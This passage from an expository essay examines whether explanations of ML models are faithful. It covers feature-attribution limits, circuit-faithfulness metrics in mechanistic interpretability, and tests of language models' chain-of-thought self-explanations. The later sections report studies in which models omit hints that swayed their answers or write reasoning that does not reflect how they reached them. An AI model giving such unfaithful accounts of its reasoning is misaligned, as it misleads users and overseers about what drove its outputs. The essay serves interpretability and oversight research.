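- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any response near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this.

Training might rarely produce the awkward pairs, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used each explanation method to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. The image results are less troubling because the researchers treated each pixel as a separate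 feature, and few people want to know how brightening one pixel slightly would change the output.

Despite the theorem, attributions still describe linear models correctly, and the gradient can still be used to answer questions about sufficiently small changes. The 0.8 still correctly describes how Jack's score differs from the baseline score, but it is a mistake to read it as the effect of a small change.

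Dr Jill can also skip the attribution and query the model, by entering 86 and 106 and looking at the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many queries such a check needs. Suppose the output never changes by more than L per unit of the feature, and one wants to detect a change of at least ε somewhere within a distance δ. Then n random queries never raise a false alarm, and they succeed with a probability of

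$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92 per cent chance. For ten features at once, a 90 per cent chance takes roughly 20,000 queries.

Günther and colleagues are also pessimistic about gradients and counterfactual explanations, because we can't use them to conclude anything definite about how an arbitrary differentiable model treats any finite sample of other inputs. They think this matters less for exploring data or debugging code than for legal or safety-critical decisions. They propose supplying more information with the explanation, such as a limit on how quickly the model's output can change.

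This standard is very strict, however. For decision trees of unlimited depth, it classes a rule such as "f gives this diagnosis to 95 per cent of patients with a heart rate above 90" as uninformative, because the rule does not rule out any pattern of diagnoses among a finite group of other patients. But the rule does make some patterns very unlikely, and most scientific evidence likewise makes possibilities unlikely without ruling them out.

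### Severe tests

Watson wants explanations to meet the ordinary standard of scientific evidence. The philosopher Deborah Mayo holds that we have evidence for a claim only to the extent that it has passed a *severe test*, one that would probably have exposed the claim if it were false. In Watson's version, a claim passes if it meets two conditions:

1. The data agree with the claim, in the sense that a measure of disagreement stays below a set threshold.
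2. If a rival claim were true, the disagreement would probably have reached that threshold.

Most explanation software does not attempt such a check. LIME and SHAP return numbers without error rates or any indication of how far from the input they apply. Sarpong and Commey describe one measure that checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the model's output. Any complete method passes automatically, so passing is no evidence that the method is right about anything else.

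Watson suggests recording how each feature's weight, and the uncertainty in that weight, vary with the size of the neighbourhood. Reporting the weight for only one size could hide a change of sign. For example, if model B's score keeps falling at the same rate above 106, the best straight line has a slope of −0.010 per beat within 10 beats of Jack's heart rate, but about +0.004 within 30 beats. When the weights are this unstable, Watson advises treating any linear explanation with caution or abandoning it.

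A severe test of one attribution needs a claim that could fail. Suppose that, according to an attribution, Jack's diagnosis depends mainly on his heart rate. Dr Jill could turn this into the claim that a normal heart rate would remove the diagnosis in more than 90 per cent of realistic records like his that f diagnoses with the disease. She draws 100 such records at random, changes the heart rate in each to normal, and accepts the claim only if at least 96 diagnoses disappear. The claim would pass at most 2.4 per cent of the time if the true share were 90 per cent or less, and more than 99 per cent of the time if it were 99 per cent. She should run the same test on other features as well, since a model that changes its diagnosis whenever anything changes would also pass. DeGrave and colleagues similarly compared the effect of swapping X-ray markers with the effects of swapping 1,000 random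 patches.

Error rates can also show which part of an explanation to believe. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares attributions for 116 features inside a language model with the effects of altering those features directly. SHAP's attributions correlated weakly but detectably with the size of the effects (0.26 for a linear classifier and 0.28 for a small neural network) and had no detectable correlation with their direction. Six of the study's 15 tests across all methods remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

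Correlated features make severe testing harder. Watson compares this to ordinary regression, where correlated predictors make each coefficient less certain. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result about rankings. If two features are nearly interchangeable, equally good models may rely on different ones. A ranking that is faithful to each model must then change from one model to the next, unless it leaves the two features unranked. An explanation may therefore change when the company retrains f and still be faithful.

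Dr Jill's test has the same weakness. If a fast heart rate and low potassium always occur together, changing the heart rate alone produces a strange input, and changing both together never shows which one f used. More queries of either kind would not solve this, but someone with access to f's program could check which value it reads.

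## Does looking inside the model settle which explanation is faithful?

Sometimes looking at the program is enough. If every weight on f's potassium input is zero, f ignores potassium, and the company can confirm this without running a test. But in a trained network, the potassium reading usually feeds into many sums along with all the other readings, and nobody can tell from the weights alone whether it affects the output.

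*Mechanistic interpretability* tries to answer such questions by describing the components that compute an output, then altering them to test the description. Researchers can leave Jack's record as it is and change a value halfway through the computation. In principle, this could distinguish the heart-first procedure from the potassium-first one, which no change to the record can do. It also doesn't require inventing impossible patients, although it may put the network into a state it would never reach by itself. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* points out that such an account is more informative than a feature attribution, but only about the network.

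### Circuits and their tests

Most of this research looks for circuits. A network can be drawn as a graph, with its components as nodes and the signals between them as edges. A circuit is the part of that graph responsible for a particular behaviour. There are other ways to describe a mechanism. For example, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions 1990s work that described small networks as machines switching between a limited number of states.

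*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the most studied circuit. The paper examines how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes a sentence that says Mary and John went to a shop and then breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The model nearly always gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John". The proposed circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information between word positions. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from it, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output.

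To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced everything the other heads contributed:

1. They ran the whole model on the sentence and subtracted its score for "John" from its score for "Mary".
2. They ran it on similar sentences with three unrelated names and averaged each head's output. The averages preserve the grammar but lose the information about which name is repeated.
3. They ran the original sentence again, with these averages in place of the real outputs of all heads outside the circuit.
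4. They compared the new difference between the two names' scores with the original one.

Let F(C) be the average difference when only the circuit C works normally, and F(M) the average difference for the whole model M. The notation C∖K means C without the components in K. Wang and colleagues set three criteria:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of components in the circuit.
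- **Minimality:** for every component v in the circuit, there is a set K of other components such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance considerably.

Faithfulness in this sense compares only outputs, so it is a form of fidelity. Completeness is closer to faithfulness proper because it requires the circuit and the model to behave alike when the same internal parts are disabled.

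A small example, adapted from theirs, shows why the difference matters. Suppose a model has two identical parts, A and B. Each outputs 1 if the heart rate is fast, and the model outputs 1 if either part does. For a patient with a fast heart rate:

| Test | Circuit {A} | Circuit {A, B} |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness: difference from the whole model | 0 | 0 |
| Completeness: difference after removing A from both | 1 | 0 |

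Suppose either of two components, A or B, is enough for a model to do a task. The circuit {A} is perfectly faithful but incomplete, because the model still works without A and the circuit does not. Removing only A from the circuit {A, B} has no effect, so the minimality test lets researchers remove B first.

GPT-2 small has backup components of this kind. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name movers at once, the difference in scores fell by only 5 per cent because backup heads took over. They added these heads to the circuit, which then achieved 87 per cent of the model's average difference of 3.56. The circuit also did well on completeness when they removed random sets of heads, but a search for the most damaging set found a gap of 3.09, so it still left out something important. A simpler circuit without the backup heads scored better on faithfulness because it came closer to the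 whole model's score, although it was a worse account of the model and easier to prove incomplete.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that, if the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name too should cause errors. With an extra sentence about Mary, the model ranked the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent with an extra sentence about John. They admit that somebody could have thought of adding such a sentence without the circuit. But the prediction could have failed, and they tested it on sentences unlike those they had used to find the circuit.

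### What replaces the missing parts

The 87 per cent figure depends on how one runs the test. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) list six choices in running such tests and find that seven earlier studies each used a different combination.

| Choice | Some of the options |
|---|---|
| Size of the components | Layers, attention heads or single neurons |
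| What to replace | A component's whole output, one connection or an entire path |
| Replacement value | Zero, an average, random noise or the value from another input |
| Word positions | All of them, or only those the circuit does not specify |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a damaged one |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |

Replacing single connections instead of whole outputs substantially raised the score of Wang and colleagues' circuit. Using replacement values from another sentence gave lower scores than using averages. The version of the test that best matched the original hypothesis gave a median score well above 100 per cent, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model did.

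A circuit's score even depends on how it is averaged across sentences. Suppose the model's score differences for two sentences are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89 per cent, but averaging the percentages for each sentence, 75 and 200, gives 138 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that switching from the first method to the second raised the real circuit's score considerably. They also found that the circuit matched the model well on average but badly on many individual sentences.

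Some of these choices change what counts as a correct explanation. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny network that other researchers had compiled from a known program, so its workings were known. One of its connections carries only the positions of the letters, which are the same for every input. Replacing that signal with the one from another input has no effect, so by that test the connection is not part of the circuit, but replacing it with zero breaks the program, which implies that it is. All three search methods they tried found the correct circuit perfectly when the search used the same kind of replacement as the circuit's definition. They conclude that defining a correct circuit requires specifying the test as well as the inputs. Shapley values similarly depend on what replaces a feature that is left out.

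*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) shows how a popular version of the test can mislead. Yavuz selected 12 neurons in a small language model that was answering multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed nothing, because the values were almost the same for every question. The model relied on these neurons, but there was no evidence that they held information about any particular capital.

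Scores can also be too high. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied five language models that copy a word from earlier in a sequence. Many researchers select particular connections for a circuit but test it with every outgoing connection of the components involved. In the largest model, this raised the accuracy of one set of connections by 85 percentage points over keeping only the selected ones. This result strongly supports Miller and colleagues' recommendation to test a circuit at the level at which researchers describe it.

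### Many circuits for one behaviour

Even when the test is fixed, several explanations may pass it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether mechanistic explanations are *identifiable*, meaning that only one explanation meets the criteria. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network is small enough that researchers can check every possible circuit.

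They tried both of the usual strategies. One is to find a circuit and then work out what it computes. They found 85 circuits that gave the right answer for every test input. They interpreted each neuron as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", whose values fit the neuron's activity. Each circuit had an average of 535.8 such interpretations, or about 45,500 across all the circuits.

The other strategy is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. For example, one can compute "exclusive or" by checking whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, so the algorithm outputs 1. If we overwrite the result of the "at least one" check with its result for the inputs 0 and 0, the algorithm outputs 0. Researchers copy the activity of the neurons that supposedly perform this check from one run of the network to another and see whether the network's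 output changes in the same way. Méloux and colleagues tested two algorithms, and both passed every such test, in a total of 159 different places.

The number of circuit interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number but did not make the explanation unique.

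In these counts, a circuit only had to produce the right outputs to be perfect, so it did not have to be complete in Wang and colleagues' sense. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But in the example with parts A and B, "A is enough" and "B is enough" are both true, and they conflict only if each is meant to be the full explanation. The two algorithms are a more serious problem, because both passed a test that changes the network's internal values.

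Large models have rival circuits too. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform Wang and colleagues' task with everything else in the model set to zero. They penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits chose the right name every time, although they shared only 96 of the 2,351 connections that appeared in either. After 20 searches, only 11 connections were common to all the circuits. They offer this explanation. If the output is roughly a sum of contributions from many connections, different sets of connections can have nearly the same sum, just as one contribution of 5 can be replaced by contributions of 3 and 2.

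Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is meaningful but that none is *the* mechanism. Their results leave more room for a common core than this suggests. The 11 shared connections alone were enough to produce the right name more than 90 per cent of the time. When they removed one of the two circuits, the rest of the model did no better than chance, even though it still contained 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections. The second circuit is therefore not simply a backup for the first. Either the 96 connections that the two circuits share are essential, or other parts of the model interfere.

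Makou and colleagues did find a common core. They searched for circuits using rare and common words separately, three times for each group. In their largest model, only about a quarter of the connections appeared in all three circuits for the same group, yet the circuits worked equally well on one another's data. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups of words accounted for nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. They conclude that the search had found different parts of one mechanism. They also used small models trained to follow two separate rules to show that their tests could detect a real difference.

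The same cross-check can give the opposite result. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits for different variants of one task can perform badly on each other's variants, which suggests that the model processes them differently. A diagram of two circuits cannot show whether the model does so.

### Does one explanation have to be right?

Some researchers want a single true account of how a network works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this ambition as a form of scientific realism. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. This makes it hard to say what would count as a single true account. Méloux and colleagues add that people prefer one coherent story and may feel they have not understood something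 if several conflicting stories fit.

Others think several explanations can be acceptable. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the search for a "One True Decomposition" of a network, and would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare rival explanations to two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results. The comparison fits only some rival circuits. If one account of GPT-2 relies on a certain attention head and another does not, they may well predict different results when the head is disabled, and researchers can test this by disabling it.

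*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes a pragmatic view but calls for stricter evidence. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis of a dead fish found apparent responses to photographs of people. Methods for finding circuits can likewise return explanations of networks with random weights. The paper therefore recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, measure how often it is wrong, and run the same analysis on a randomised network. It also recommends more targeted interventions where several parts of a network are each enough to produce an output.

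A third response is to look for better criteria. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, start from a case in which two research teams published inconsistent explanations of what appeared to be the same model. To choose between such rivals, they propose *explanatory virtues*, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They collect these from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

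- **Bayesian:** the explanation makes the data probable, and it accounts for several observations together better than one at a time.
- **Kuhnian:** it is consistent and simple, and it predicts new data.
- **Deutschian:** it is testable and *hard to vary*.
- **Nomological:** it appeals to general laws.

They give most of these a formula. For instance, an explanation E is hard to vary if no small edit would raise

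$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E)$$

where k measures E's complexity. "The model diagnoses the disease when the heart rate is above 90, except on Tuesdays" fails this test if the day makes no difference, since deleting the exception makes the explanation simpler without making it fit worse.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the most important virtues for choosing between explanations are simplicity, being hard to vary and success with new data. They find that current methods often neglect simplicity and general principles. They are more hopeful about *compact proofs*, which use an explanation of a model to prove how well the model performs.

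The virtues would rule out many bad explanations, but the simplest one can be wrong. In the earlier example, {A} is simpler than {A, B} and fits the model's outputs equally well. We can tell that {A} is wrong only by disabling A, so the data must include that result for us to choose correctly. The virtues also give us no way to choose between {A} and {B}, which are equally simple and fit equally well. Méloux and colleagues report that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their experiments. Better criteria are worth having, but I think new interventions will settle more of these disputes.

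Dr Jill may not need a unique circuit. All 85 of Méloux and colleagues' circuits use both inputs, because nothing can compute "exclusive or" from one input alone. Someone who asked only whether the network uses both would get the same answer from every circuit. Similarly, suppose disabling every route from Jack's heart rate removed his diagnosis, and disabling every route from his potassium level never affected it. Dr Jill would then have good evidence about what f relied on, even if researchers still disagreed about the steps in between.

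## Can a language model explain its own answers faithfully?

Suppose the hospital replaces f with a language model, which reads Dr Jill's notes on Jack and writes a diagnosis. Dr Jill can ask the model why it gave that diagnosis, and it will write a fluent reply, called a *self-explanation*. The model generates this reply one word at a time, as it did the diagnosis, so nothing guarantees that the reply describes how the model reached the diagnosis.

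An explanation written after the answer cannot have affected it. But many models write out their reasoning first, in a text known as a *chain of thought*. The model uses this text as input when it produces the answer, so the text may affect the answer. Asking for an explanation can also change the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that such requests can make predictions less accurate. If Dr Jill asks for a diagnosis and an explanation, she might therefore get a different diagnosis than if she had asked for the diagnosis alone.

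*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *explanatory faithfulness*, whether an explanation reflects how the model made its decision, from *causal faithfulness*, whether the decision depended on the written reasoning. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as causally faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the written steps, and unfaithful when that influence bypasses them.

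*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) gives an example of such a shortcut, in which a model has to say whether the product of the two smallest primes is greater than their sum. Its reasoning gives the sum as "2 + 3 = 23", but the next line compares 6 with 5 and correctly concludes that the answer is yes. The model must have got the 5 from somewhere other than the line above. Another model might answer yes to every question about prime numbers, whatever steps it wrote first.

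### Does the explanation mention the hint?

One popular test gives the model a bad reason for an answer and checks whether the explanation admits to it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)".
3. Keep the questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of its explanations for those answers mention the hint.

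In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues popularised a test of whether a model's explanation mentions what biased its answer. They found that models often justified the biased answer without mentioning the source of the bias. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), when these models used a hint, they mentioned it only 1 to 20 per cent of the time. The same paper cites a 2026 study by Young of 12 models with publicly available weights, which scored between 39.7 and 89.9 per cent. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did.

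These figures can't be read as progress from one year to the next, because the studies used different models. The results also depend on what counts as mentioning a hint. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves out this test for that reason. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier study in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but that study used only one kind of hint and one set of questions.

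Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that leaving a hint out of the written reasoning does not by itself prove that the reasoning is unfaithful. Suppose a hint makes the model reconsider Jack's pulse, and its reasoning then argues from the pulse to the diagnosis without mentioning the hint. The written steps led to the answer, so the reasoning is causally faithful. But Dr Jill would wrongly think that the pulse was enough, when the model had read the same pulse differently without the hint.

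The hint test also includes only hints that worked, so a model that mentioned everything in its prompt would get a perfect score. Cheah and colleagues use a measure that avoids this. They insert a word into a question, such as "secretly" in a story about Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The explanation should mention the word if it changes the model's answer about Jordan's motive, say from being helpful to taking credit, and leave it out otherwise. The score is the correlation, over many questions, between whether the word changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. A model that mentions everything scores zero. The measure counts a word as having no influence if it makes the model much less sure of its answer without changing it.

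Hints may also stop being useful as a test, because the test only works when a hint misleads the model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* points out that newer models are less likely to be misled.

### Does the answer depend on the reasoning?

Causal faithfulness needs a different kind of test, in which researchers alter the chain of thought. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four such tests, which Tamera Lanham and colleagues developed in 2023. They found that the results varied between models and tasks.

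| Test | What researchers do to the reasoning | What the answer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off partway and ask for the answer | Change |
| Adding mistakes | Put an error into one step and let the model continue | Change |
| Filler tokens | Replace it with meaningless symbols, such as dots | Change |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first part and let the model continue | Stay the same |

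A model can fail the first three tests even if its explanation is true. On an easy question, it may work out the answer internally by the same steps it writes down, and would then give the same answer without the text. Passing the tests also doesn't show that the explanation is true. If a hint shaped every line of the reasoning and the answer followed from those lines, removing them would change the answer even if they never mentioned the hint.

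Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, in *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the model instead of the text. They erase the information in one reasoning step from the model's parameters and ask the question again. If the answer changes, the model was probably relying on that information. This method comes closer to testing what the model relied on, but as Sun and colleagues point out, it covers only information stated in the reasoning. It is also hard to use in mathematics, where erasing a number or an operator may disrupt unrelated calculations.

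### Can the explanation predict other answers?

The remaining tests treat a self-explanation as a claim about what the model would do with a different input. The most direct test is to ask the model for a counterfactual. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had models classify a text, such as a film review, and then edit it as little as possible so that their own classification would change. They then gave the edited text back to the model and checked whether the classification changed.

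Across ten models from two families, the share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. The edits mostly stayed close to the original text, so the larger models were not succeeding by rewriting everything. But replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would flip almost any competent classifier, so the larger models may simply have understood film reviews better. The study did not compare their edits with edits by another model.

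Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the model to name the key evidence for its answer before editing the input text. This made the explanations more plausible, because the edits fell more often on words that human annotators had marked as important, but less faithful, because the edits flipped the answer less often.

A broader test is whether an explanation helps someone else predict the model's behavior. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) evaluates explanations by whether a reader can use them to infer the model's answers to new inputs, and whether those inferences are correct. But a reader might have guessed the answers anyway, so *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) has people and language models predict them both with and without the explanation.

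*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this comparison into a score, the *normalized simulatability gain*:

$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_{\text{with}}-A_{\text{without}}}{1-A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here A is the share of the model's answers that an observer predicts correctly, measured once with the explanation and once without it. If an explanation raises this share from 80 to 86 per cent, it removes 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, so the score is 0.3. A negative score means the explanation misled the observer.

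The study covered 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and used 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. The two cases in a pair usually came from real records and differed in at most two features, so the test did not depend on unrealistic cases. Five language models, including some of the 18, acted as observers. The explanations from all 18 models helped the observers, with scores from 11 to 37 per cent.

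Some of the shortfall comes from inconsistency in the models' answers, not from their explanations. Qwen3-32B, for instance, does not always give the same answer to the same question, so even an observer who knew its most likely answer to every question would score 77.8 per cent. An observer who read its explanations would score 35.6 per cent.

Between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations misled all five observers. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. Explanations of moral choices scored 6 per cent on average, compared with 42.8 per cent for explanations of diabetes predictions.

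The scores do not show that the explanations accurately described the models. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations did better, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For GPT-5 models, the score was 35.9 per cent with their own explanations and 31.7 per cent with those from other families. In all five families, explanations from models in other families provided at least 88 per cent of the benefit. Observers could therefore have learned most of the same things from another model's explanations, perhaps because these models tend to weigh the same evidence in similar ways. The small advantage of a model's own explanations is better evidence that they draw on something in the model itself.

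### How far do the tests agree?

Researchers who use two of these tests on the same explanations often get conflicting results. For example, *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* compares two measures across six datasets and four models and finds that they conflict on roughly half of the explanations. One measure averages three checks, including whether the explanation contains the answers to questions that the model generates from it. The other tests whether the model changes its answer when it is shown a version of the explanation rewritten to support a different answer.

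The figure of one half probably exaggerates the conflict. The researchers counted an explanation as faithful on the first measure only if its score was in the top quarter for its dataset. If the second measure passed three-quarters of the explanations, the two would disagree on half of them even if they ranked every explanation in the same order. Many of the explanations also supported an answer the model had not given, because the researchers asked it to write a new explanation for the correct answer when it got a question wrong.

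To find out which measures are wrong, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* obtained them by editing facts that a model relies on. In its tests, some measures, including all four of Lanham's, often did no better than chance. Measures that gave a graded score did better than those that gave a yes-or-no answer.

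This experiment has two limitations. In the main tests, the researchers put the altered facts in the prompt instead of changing the model's parameters. They also wrote the explanations themselves so that each one clearly matched one version of the model. The measures might do better or worse on a model's explanations of its own answers.

*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) gets known answers from another source, tasks in which the output reveals what the model must have computed on the way. Suppose someone has to add 17 and 25 and double the result, and writes 64. They almost certainly forgot to carry the one and doubled 32, whatever their written working shows. The paper uses tasks of this kind to label 3,066 chains of thought from ten models.

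Most measures performed close to chance and got worse as the chains got longer. The best measure for whole chains scored 0.70, meaning it ranked a faithful chain above an unfaithful one 70 per cent of the time, where chance is 50 per cent. A different measure was best for single steps, but it scored only 0.59. Both required a lot of computation, and neither result carried over to other settings. These labels exist only for tasks where the computation can be inferred from the outputs. Still, this study and *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* got their known answers in quite different ways and reached similar conclusions.

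*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, by Sun and colleagues, tests whether training a model to do better on one measure also improves its scores on others. Their method, FaithMATE, samples several chains of thought for each question, scores them with one measure, and trains the model to write more like the highest-scoring ones. They tested it with three small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions.

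| Training target | Measures tested | Cases that improved |
|---|---|---|
| One of Lanham's four tests | The other three | 96 of 144 |
| One of Lanham's four tests | Erasing steps from the parameters | 40 of 48 |
| Erasing steps from the parameters | Tests that leave the parameters alone | 47 of 55 |

Improvement in 96 out of 144 cases is a weak connection, because about half would improve by chance if the measures had nothing in common. Some pairs conflicted. Training on added mistakes made the paraphrasing score worse in 8 of 12 cases, probably because a model does well on the added-mistakes test by reacting to changes in its reasoning and on the paraphrasing test by ignoring them.

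Sun and colleagues recommend the erasing test as the more reliable target for training. The success rates, 85 per cent (47 out of 55) and 83 per cent (40 out of 48), are only weak support for this. The size of the gains is better evidence. Training on one of Lanham's tests produced from about a fifth to more than four-fifths of the improvement that training on the erasing test itself produced.

### Do these tests suit self-explanations?

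Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that many of the existing tests were unsuitable from the start. Tests that alter the input rely on the three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified, and language models strain all of them:

- A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so a single run proves little.
- Removing a comma can change its answer, so researchers cannot count on similar inputs producing similar answers.
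- It may ignore the input and rely on what it already knows. Some models still predict the sentiment of a text after researchers have deleted every word that expresses it.

Better experiments can deal with much of this. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that looks for odd behaviour in answers to real users' prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a program containing a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It gave the wrong range for the function's output in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers count an edit as effective only if it changes the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and they filter out behaviour that shifts with trivial rewording.

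The third objection partly supports the tests. If an explanation attributes an answer to certain words and the model gives the same answer without them, there is good reason to doubt the explanation, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. They do not address tests of prediction, which provide the main evidence in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They still think faithfulness matters, since in their view nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation.

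A harder question is whether language models have any special knowledge of themselves. Herrewijnen and colleagues say that models have no access to the processes that generate their answers, so their explanations are unlikely to reflect introspection. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* takes the small advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that models have some access. Part of this advantage could come from the model rereading its private reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which write no private reasoning, still had an advantage of 1.7 points.

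Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They trained each model on data about itself and, separately, on the same kind of data about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. This suggests that any advantage is slight and depends on the test, but it does not refute the earlier finding, because the models were smaller, had special training, and answered yes-or-no questions instead of writing explanations. An explanation can also be true without introspection, just as a doctor can correctly say why a colleague ordered a test.

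### Training models to explain themselves

To improve explanations, Cheah and colleagues first trained two small models to predict whether an inserted word would change their answers. The correlation between the models' predictions and the actual effects rose from near zero to more than 0.66, but the models still failed to mention the influential words when they explained their answers.

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned an inserted word exactly when it had changed the answer. The correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on tasks outside the training set. If half of the inserted words change the answer and the explanations mention half of all inserted words, a correlation of 0.664 means about 83 per cent of explanations correctly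 include or omit the word.

The improvement carried over less well to other kinds of influence. After training on random words, Llama-3.1-8B became somewhat better at mentioning a user's stated opinion, but Qwen3-8B did not, and training on opinions did not help either model with random words. Karvonen and colleagues report a similar limit in work by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, whose training method gained 35 percentage points on questions with hints but only 2 on more general questions. Ordinary training may reduce faithfulness. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a finding that rewarding a model only for correct answers lowers the faithfulness of its reasoning by 10 to 14 points without changing its accuracy.

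More varied training data seems to help. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on the results of their prompt edits. Both became much better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to a different kind of conversation. They also improved on questions with hints, which the training data was not designed for. But they did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which saw only the conversation and had no training on their behaviour. Giving Opus tools that read a model's internal activity did not improve its predictions.

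Training the models to write full explanations worked less well. The larger model's accuracy in attributing its answers to hints rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the smaller model did not improve. For other behaviour, the new explanations helped weak observers predict the model but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims about what would have changed the answer were often wrong.

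Dr Jill can check a specific claim that the model makes about its own diagnosis. If the model writes that it would not have diagnosed the disease without Jack's pulse of 96, she can change the pulse in her notes, run the model thirty times on each version, and compare how often the diagnosis appears. She would learn whether the diagnosis depends on the pulse, but not whether the model went through the steps it wrote down.

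## Does an explanation succeed if it helps the person who gets it?

Dr Jill may not care which steps the language model went through, as long as its explanation helps her treat Jack. Several philosophers and computer scientists accept this pragmatic standard, judging whether an explanation succeeds by what it enables the person who receives it to do.

### Understanding as an ability

For Páez, people show that they understand something by using it successfully. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Henk de Regt, a student who has memorised that carbon dioxide causes global warming can answer an exam question correctly, but she doesn't understand the warming until she grasps how the gas produces it. Similarly, people understand a model if they can correctly predict its output in other circumstances, or can repair, improve or even game it. Others can test these abilities without guessing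 what anyone is thinking. There is no single benchmark, because an engineer and a patient need to do different things.

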